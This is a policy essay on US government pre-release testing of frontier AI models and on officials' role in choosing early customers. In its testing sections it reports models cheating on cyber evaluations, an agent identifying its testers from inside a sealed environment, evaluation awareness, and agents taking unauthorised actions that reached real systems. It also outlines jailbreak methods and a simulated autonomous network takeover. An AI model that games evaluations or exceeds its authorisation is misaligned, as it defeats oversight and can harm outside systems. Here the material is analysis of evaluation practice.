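Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is hard to reconcile with the June order, which disclaimed any requirement for government clearance. According to a Reuters account carried by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks and dealing with them. Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to important models, provide staff to help with tests, and set aside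 significant computing power for government testing and research.

The dispute over customers continued after the legal controls ended. At that point, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations approved on 26 June. It was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, even though Commerce no longer required a licence for them.

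### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5. The strongest of its three versions was called Sol. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source code underneath Google's Chrome browser. Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", a danger level for cyber capability in the company's internal safety rules. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 graphics-chip hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards.

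The government had seen a preview of the model by then. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the request to limit the launch came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June.

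OpenAI agreed to the request, so the release decision was formally the company's own. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That's likely, but a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the launch before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

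OpenAI's announcement also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. On X, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning a launch with open access. The two statements are compatible, but Altman's suggests that OpenAI wouldn't have held the model back if nobody had asked.

About 20 partners got access at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). There are three descriptions of how OpenAI and the government settled on them:

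- In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.
- OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, as one in which it supplied names and the government gave feedback.
- Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

The first sounds like notification, the second like consultation and the third like a veto. They are consistent if OpenAI proposed every name and officials could reject some. It isn't publicly known whether officials ever rejected a name or what grounds they would have used. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any of the partners.

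Other outsiders had used the model before these partners did. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote at the public launch that he had been testing it for months. OpenAI had evidently been giving early versions to people it picked, and the government's request applied to the launch.

The preview lasted 13 days, during which CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, two days after a source told Axios that the administration had given it permission. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that all the testing was voluntary.

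Testing seems to have affected the model. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after going back and forth with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities impressive. It's less clear whether testing affected the release date. Before the preview began, Altman told staff he hoped for a public release a couple of weeks later, and that is roughly when it came. Perhaps the tests went as expected, or OpenAI made its changes quickly enough to keep to the plan.

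### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back its next major model, Astra, because of its own tests. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. After more evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company's rules required stronger safeguards before release.

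OpenAI limited the launch of Astra on 3 September in two ways. Organisations in its Daybreak programme received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could repair their vulnerabilities. This head start was much shorter than the one Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners. OpenAI also kept Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, with no announced end date, so ordinary customers were due to get a less capable version.

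OpenAI presented these limits as its own decision. The public record doesn't show whether White House officials saw, changed or approved the list of organisations, though the June order left room for them to do so.

### Did a test result determine who received the model?

The administration would fill some of these gaps by answering a 3 August letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators asked which officials decide on customer access and by what standards, how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether a company can present technical evidence or appeal. They acknowledged that the security concerns behind the June interventions may have been real.

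In the table, "partly" means that a test result helps explain why access was narrow but not why particular users were chosen.

| Model | Who chose or limited the first users | How long the limit lasted | Did a test result determine who received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose about 50 organisations. The White House opposed about 70 more. | Unclear | No, as far as is known. The reported reasons were security and computing power for government use. |
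| Fable 5 | Anthropic offered it to the public. Commerce then barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone. | 18 days | Partly. A jailbreak report prompted the order, but the order sorted users by nationality. |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic chose the first partners. Commerce later approved more than 100 US institutions by name. | 14 days for the approved institutions, longer for other partners | No, as far as is known. The jailbreak report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. |
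| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI proposed about 20 partners, and the government gave feedback or approval. | 13 days | Partly. Its capability led officials to ask for a limited launch, but no known result explains the choice of partners. |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, through Daybreak. Any government role is unknown. | Days for most paying customers. No announced end for the strongest cyber capabilities. | Partly. OpenAI's tests led it to restrict those capabilities, but no known result explains which testers received them. |

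## What can a pre-release test show, and does it say who should have the model?

Outsiders know of no test result that determined who received any of these models. Officials may have had relevant results and kept them secret or ignored them. It's also possible that even good testing can't show who should have a model.

Much of the public detail about how governments test models comes from CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

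### How a government tests an unreleased model

Testing is voluntary in both countries, so it starts with an agreement. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Three more agreements in May 2026 brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

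The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access shows them some of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access shows them all of these and lets them retrain the model.

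Next, the testers measure what the model can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next:

- **Light:** automated questions and tasks. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- **Standard:** staff also look for ways to get more out of the model and devise new attacks. This takes one to two weeks.
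- **Elevated:** experts probe the model at length, and the work may include a study of human uplift. This can take several weeks.

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. To measure it, testers can compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. Testers also need questions the model hasn't seen in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI and kept private for this reason.

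Testers may try to get past a model's safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request, inventing a role for the model to play, or leading up to the request over a long conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. Testers can also automate the attacks. In February 2026, AISI published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

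Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can fix the safeguards and resubmit the model. Separately, AISI publishes many of its findings, but CAISI has stopped publishing its own, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. That supports part of the poorly sourced claim about the National Cyber Director, but it doesn't show who gave the instruction.

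### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Staff had built an imitation of a company's computer network, called "The Last Ones", and directed the model to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

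Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

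AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. Anthropic hadn't announced a new model in between, so a test report can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

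The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access to them, but made no claim about well-defended networks.

### Why a good result is weak evidence of safety

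It's easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. When a model completes a task, testers have established a lower bound on its ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. When it fails, someone with better tools or more patience might still succeed. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. An attacker who paid for more tokens could therefore get more out of the model than AISI did.

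Testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That's enough to run the light tests but not to check them and write a report at AISI's usual pace. The 30 days in the US order, or about 21 working days, would be a large improvement. But 30 days is a maximum, and the developer may still be changing the model.

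Deeper access would let testers find more, but at some risk to the developer. With grey-box access, for example, someone could work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and confidentiality agreements can probably contain the risk. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may be appropriate when the release decision depends on the results.

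CAISI also has few resources for this work. ABC News puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more money and prominence, while others worried about its independence.

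AISI has more money, but it depends on foreign companies for the models. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to one of the models, Mythos 5.1. The decision about who could have the model therefore also determined who could test it. In October, the UK's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test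 latest AI models, minister says*.

Even with more time and money for testing, a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff from inside a sealed computing environment, despite AISI's precautions. This shows that an agent can learn who its testers are, but not that it would hide its abilities from them. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

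A score can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to measure.

Some harm can arise before a model has any customers. In late July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests with agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of them, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some reached real systems outside the test, although AISI found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access and reduced safeguards, which made the capability test realistic but also more dangerous. Neither a ban on release nor careful customer selection would have prevented these incidents.

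### From a test result to an estimate of misuse

Even an accurate test doesn't give the risk of releasing a model. AISI writes that evaluators also need to work out how a capability could lead to harm in the real world, which takes information about factors outside the model and about the people who might misuse it. A simple expression, with invented numbers, shows how much the outside information can matter:

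expected misuse = N × h × u × f

- N is the number of user accounts.
- h is the share of accounts in hostile hands, whether the holder is a criminal, a disloyal employee or a thief who has stolen a password.
- u is the model's uplift, here the number of extra serious break-ins that an average hostile user would achieve in a year with the model's full help.
- f is the chance that a hostile user gets past the safeguards.

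Suppose the tests suggest an uplift of 0.5 break-ins and a 1 in 50 chance that the safeguards fail. The developer could supply the model to 50 vetted organisations with 20 accounts each, or 1,000 accounts in total. If 1 account in 10,000 is hostile, the expected number of hostile accounts is 0.1, and expected misuse is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001 break-ins a year.

Now suppose the developer opens the same model to a million accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. About 20 of those 1,000 hostile accounts get past the safeguards, and together they carry out 10 extra break-ins a year.

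The public release leads to 10,000 times as much expected misuse with the same model and safeguards, because it has a thousand times as many accounts and each is ten times as likely to be hostile. Tests of the model help estimate uplift and safeguard failure, while customer selection changes the number of accounts and the share that are hostile.

Better safeguards can make up for some of the difference. If the developer reduced the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, the public release would lead to an expected 0.1 break-ins a year. Giving the 50 organisations a version with no safeguards would still lead to fewer, at 0.05. This is the reasoning behind supplying something like Mythos 5 to a few partners and something like Fable 5 to everyone, and it holds only as long as the vetting works.

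The expression is too simple in several ways. Its terms aren't really independent, because a foreign intelligence service that steals a hospital's password is probably better at defeating safeguards than an average hostile member of the public. If such a thief succeeded half the time instead of 1 time in 50, expected misuse from the vetted release would rise from 0.001 to 0.025. Developers can also vary the safeguards by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If the developer checks applicants' identities, testers can learn something about the hostile share by trying to open an account under a false name.

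An average can also hide how bad the worst case is. In the public release, 20 of the 1,000 hostile users might each find their own way past the safeguards. Alternatively, there might be a 1 in 50 chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and all 1,000 get through. The expected number of break-ins is 10 in both cases, but a universal jailbreak would lead to 500 if somebody published one.

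The expression also leaves out harm that a model causes without a hostile user, as in AISI's July tests. It leaves out the benefits of release too, so a government that only minimised expected misuse would let nobody have the model.

### Testers don't need the names, but they do need to know the audience

If two lists of 50 organisations would receive the same model with the same safeguards, but 1 account in 10,000 is hostile on the first list and 1 in 5,000 on the second, the second list leads to twice as much expected misuse. This stays true even if the uplift turns out to be ten times what the testers thought. As long as uplift and safeguard failure are the same for both lists, they cancel out of the comparison, so better testing wouldn't help anyone choose between the lists.

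The people who test models have no special knowledge of how honest or secure an organisation is, which favours separating safety review from customer selection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also treats assessing models and qualifying partners as separate processes, and calls for public criteria that qualify partners by their function.

A test can still suggest what kind of organisation needs help. AISI's result for Mythos Preview points to those with small, weakly defended networks. But there are many such organisations, and the result doesn't indicate which should come first or whether they need the model at all. AISI advised them to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs.

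Complete independence is harder to defend, because nobody can judge whether a release is safe without some idea of who will have the model. On the numbers above, an official who tolerates at most 0.5 expected break-ins a year would accept the vetted release but not the public one. That official couldn't correctly say whether the model was safe without knowing which release was meant. AISI made a related point in 2024, writing that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

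Who will have the model also affects how it is tested. AISI tries to imitate the people who might cause the harm, so if it's worried about beginners, it uses the kind of prompts beginners write. If only vetted companies will have the model, testers might learn more by imitating a disloyal employee or an expert with a stolen account.

In each case, the testers need to know the type of user, the number of accounts and the checks that applicants must pass. A report can therefore give an estimate for each breadth of release without naming a customer. This example uses the same invented numbers and adds a release to businesses whose identity the developer has checked. Because testing gives only a lower bound on ability, the example also includes estimates for an uplift four times as high.

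| Breadth of release | Accounts | Expected hostile accounts | Chance safeguards fail | Break-ins a year if uplift is 0.5 | Break-ins a year if uplift is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations, no safeguards | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Vetted organisations, ordinary safeguards | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 50 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Identity-checked businesses, ordinary safeguards | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
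| General availability, ordinary safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 10 | 40 |

With a limit of 0.5, the official could allow every release except general availability, even at the higher uplift. A yes-or-no designation, such as the NSA's classified threshold, doesn't contain this information. Anyone who wants to give testers a veto would also have to specify how broad a release must be for the veto to apply.

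The testers would have to get the hostile shares elsewhere, perhaps from a developer's records of past abuse or from an intelligence agency. If nobody can estimate the shares well, the testers can instead calculate how many hostile accounts the limit allows. At the higher uplift, a release with ordinary safeguards stays within 0.5 break-ins if it has no more than 12 hostile accounts. A release with no safeguards stays within the limit only if the expected number of hostile accounts is 0.25 or less, or roughly a one in four chance that the whole customer list contains one hostile account. Whoever chooses the customers would then have to show that the list meets the relevant condition, and the testers would not need to see the list.

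The estimate holds only if the actual customers fit the description. Suppose one of the 50 organisations is a cloud company that plans to build the model into a product with 200,000 users. The release would no longer be limited to 1,000 vetted accounts, so whoever chose the company would have to ask the testers for a new estimate. The testers would need to know about the 200,000 users and the checks those users had passed, but not the company's name.

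## What can go wrong when the government that tests also picks the customers?

Testers don't need to choose a model's customers or even know their names. A government could therefore separate the two jobs, but it would have little reason to if combining them did no harm. Critics of the US arrangement think it could do a lot of harm, although most of them want frontier models tested. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's release, says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that such models should be "rigorously tested". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle. They object to officials deciding who gets access without published rules.

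Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced some of the best evidence that officials decide which customers get early access. On 30 October the government sent the group a list describing 30 records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of them are messages to AI developers identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

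If this second-hand account is accurate, developers proposed partners and officials cleared them. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's July claim that the scope of a release is entirely up to the company. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, two weeks after GPT-6 Astra launched, so the practice continued after the GPT-5.6 preview.

### Favours and punishments

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one developer's model but lets through a competitor's, perhaps from a company in which his family has invested.

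This kind of favouritism works only if early access is valuable, officials have wide discretion, and outsiders cannot check their decisions. All three conditions held in 2026. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a government that controls a point everyone must pass through can reward its allies and punish its enemies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects any such choke point to become "a tool of political power" for a later administration, however good the original intentions.

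Nobody has shown that officials granted or refused early access to a model as a political favour or punishment. The closest evidence comes from government purchasing. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. A higher court could still reverse the ruling.

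Officials who punish a critic through purchasing might do the same through early access, but the ruling doesn't show that they did. There is some circumstantial evidence that they did. David Sacks was one of the officials who doubted in April that Anthropic had the computing power to serve more Mythos customers. Six months earlier, according to the law firm Jones Walker, he had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". But even if he disliked Anthropic, he could have been right about its computing power.

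There is also evidence on the other side. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. If the action was a punishment, it was a mild one, since Commerce let more than 100 institutions back onto Mythos 5 after two weeks. If officials only clear names from a developer's list, they can't add a party committee that the developer left off, but they could still strike one out or hint that they would welcome an addition.

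### Firms that have already read the rules

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories, who disagree about most things, include the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the biggest developers' models.

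They accepted that the government might have to keep parts of the framework secret, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They didn't ask the government to stop helping to choose customers.

An organisation that knows the criteria for becoming a trusted partner can prepare to meet them, for example by commissioning a security audit or hiring staff who can fix the flaws the model finds. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed the lack of such criteria and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. A bank with a Washington office can follow that advice more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used code.

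Large developers have had more access to the people writing the rules. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, although Forlini found that some smaller firms attended the August briefing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that the White House invited the leaders of five large companies to the signing planned for May, and that a few last-minute calls then stopped the order.

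The coalition's argument is weaker for open-source developers than it appears. According to Axios, the framework exempts open models. Their developers may therefore be better off even if they are worse informed, because they avoid a review that OpenAI and Anthropic have to go through. A small developer of closed models has a stronger complaint, because it can't tell what tests its next model will have to pass.

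The letter was mainly about developers, while De Mooy makes a similar argument about customers. She notes that roughly 100 organisations had access without any published criteria, and calls this "industrial policy without accountability". She expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. That seems likely, but outsiders can't measure the bias without seeing the list. A list full of large firms might also be the right one if most people depend on their products.

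Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argues in his essay *What Should Be Done* that a small group of early users will mostly consist of organisations that already have economic and political power, including the federal government. He thinks a democratic republic can't safely leave the most powerful technology to a few such organisations that use it out of public view. Ball works at OpenAI, which loses money when the government limits its customers, though he also calls the security concerns behind the limits serious. His worry is about how few organisations get access, so it would apply equally to a list of 20 that OpenAI chose alone.

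### Would people believe the test?

A government that finds a model dangerous gains a reason to restrict who can use it. If that government also influences the customer list, outsiders may wonder whether it wanted to find the model dangerous.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A disinterested tester reports danger for 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of the harmless ones. It raises 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are correct. A second tester gains influence over customers each time it reports danger, which tempts it to report 40% of the harmless models. It raises the same 18 correct alarms but 32 false ones, so only 36% of its alarms are correct.

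An outsider who thinks the tester is equally likely to be honest or biased should put the figure at 47%. So an honest tester loses credibility if people merely suspect it of bias, and those who ignore its true warnings as a result are harmed.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is an extreme example of an official claim of danger that did not hold up. Officials had relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the government installed them. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. But the claim of danger came from officials in a contract dispute, not from a test of a model's capabilities.

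CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards is more encouraging. If Anthropic reported it accurately, the testers didn't adjust their opinion to fit the controls their parent department had imposed.

A biased tester might also call an unsafe model safe. Officials have a reason to do this if their agency wants to use the model or if they expect to be blamed for a shutdown. Publishing the test lets other people repeat it, which is how Anthropic answered the Amazon jailbreak report. Nobody outside government can repeat a test that uses a classified benchmark.

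### What developers tell their testers

A developer knows things about its model that a tester may not find in 30 days. It may have seen an odd failure during training, or one of its staff may have recently bypassed the safeguards. If the tester can influence who buys the model, the developer has a reason to withhold that information.

This argument is inferred from incentives. No public evidence shows that a developer hid anything from US testers because it feared losing customers, and such evidence would be hard to obtain.

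Developers could still have a strong incentive to conceal weaknesses. Ball writes that they recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Suppose a developer finds a weakness and expects that reporting it would cost four weeks of normal sales. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone later discovers the concealment, the developer loses less on average by staying silent, unless discovery would cost more than 40 weeks of sales. This example exaggerates the temptation, because real developers also care about their reputation and the harm their models might do.

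From what outsiders can see, companies have mostly cooperated with officials. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised officials earlier access and more help with tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington during the GPT-5.6 preview. But a company can hand over a model and answer every question while withholding information that nobody asked for.

Testers can get developers to cooperate without any power over sales. All five developers with CAISI agreements signed them before the June order gave officials a role in choosing customers. But a tester with no power at all can't punish a developer that misleads it.

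Most of the temptation in the example comes from the delay, so an official who could only postpone a release would create the same temptation without seeing a customer list. Taking the government out of customer selection would therefore improve candour only a little, unless the testers also had no say in the release decision. The improvement would mainly be in candour about commercial information, such as the names of foreign customers. But the withheld records suggest that developers handed over even their customer lists.

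### Tester, gatekeeper and customer

The NSA's director has the final say on which models the order covers, and the NSA was among the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. The Department of War helps lead the framework, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government is therefore testing products it also wants to buy, while helping to decide who else can have them.

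The April dispute over Mythos Preview shows how these roles can conflict. Officials reportedly opposed giving 70 more customers access partly because they feared it would leave too little computing power for the government. A private customer with the same fear could have complained, paid more or gone elsewhere, but it couldn't have used the authority of the White House to object to the other customers.

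The August ruling describes even more direct pressure. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. After acting against the company, the department kept negotiating and told it "we are very close here".

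Hegseth was bargaining over the government's own contract, and no report connects it with the customer list for Mythos. But an official in the same position could delay a decision on a company's other customers to get better terms for his own department.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It spies on foreign communications, and unknown flaws in foreign software help it do that, so it might prefer that some partners didn't find and fix them. This motive is speculative, and nothing suggests that it affected a decision in 2026.

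The government has a fair claim to some of a developer's capacity. The judge who ruled for Anthropic also accepted that the department can choose its own suppliers, and an agency that uses a model every day will probably be better at testing the next one. But the government could secure that capacity with an ordinary contract.

### No reasons, notice or appeal

Suppose a water company hopes to become a trusted partner and never hears back. The developer may have left it off the list, or an official may have removed it. The company can't tell which, so it doesn't know whom to ask.

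De Mooy thinks a developer that disagrees with the government's decision should get a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, a clear way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. She would set a maximum length for each review, and the developer could release the model if time ran out. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name the law they were using. She also wants published criteria for choosing early users, but her proposals for notice and appeal are for developers, so they wouldn't directly help the water company.

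Anthropic got almost none of this in June. Harvard Law Review describes the Commerce Department's order as a secret letter that arrived without warning, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball puts the notice at about 90 minutes. Ball also argued that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy the government, and he predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within two weeks of that prediction, so it was too pessimistic. He may still have been right that there was no standard, because no one has published one.

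The August ruling gives some legal support to the demand for notice. The judge held that the Constitution required the government to give Anthropic due process before labelling it a supply chain risk, and that officials hadn't shown any urgency that would justify skipping it. A hospital that never received early access would have a weaker case, because it would be claiming a benefit it never had.

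The White House's main defence is secrecy. It argues that parts of the evaluation must stay confidential because tests related to national security could involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In the lawsuit, the government went further and claimed that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". One exemption it cites for withholding the framework itself covers classified information, although in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

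There is a good case for hiding the partners' names, since an attacker could use them to look for the partner with the weakest security. A general rule for qualifying would probably be much less useful to an attacker. De Mooy notes that companies have long been able to learn from export rules which encryption strengths and computer speeds trigger controls, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

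### Is approving customers a prior restraint?

US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get official permission before they speak, which they call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films because it didn't guarantee a prompt decision by a court. A system that licenses speech needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges, and the government has to justify a refusal. As far as outsiders know, the process for clearing trusted partners has none of these features. If supplying a model counts as speech, the process is vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

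People who think it does count can point out that a model's answers are mostly text, that the developer shapes them, and that readers have a right to receive information. They also have a partial precedent in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint. But the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

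The main counter-argument is that officials are worried about what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed restrictions on a program because it unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A model that breaks into networks looks similar, but it also writes essays, and withholding it from a customer stops both uses. A court might accept limits on hacking more readily than a ban on the whole model.

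The government could also reply that it restrained nobody because OpenAI agreed to a request, but that defense might fail. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that said it only advised distributors about objectionable books, because its notices carried an implied threat of prosecution. Whether OpenAI faced similar pressure depends partly on what officials told it in private.

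Export law gives developers some protection. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rules exempt software that is already widely available, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, but would have had more trouble claiming it for Mythos 5, which only a few partners had. So a developer that limits a model's release for safety reasons may make it easier for the government to control that model.

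The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers in return for allowing its release. It offers no example from the release process, but the administration had already issued an order against "woke AI". Such a demand would be much harder to defend than a limit on hacking, because it would target the opinions a model expresses. The August ruling doesn't settle whether officials could make such demands, since it concerned retaliation for Anthropic's own criticism.

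### Foreign users and allied governments

The institutions that Commerce approved for Mythos 5 in June were all American. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait, although the company had chosen them for the same defensive work. A government answers to its own citizens, so it will tend to put them first even if a foreign team maintains software that Americans use.

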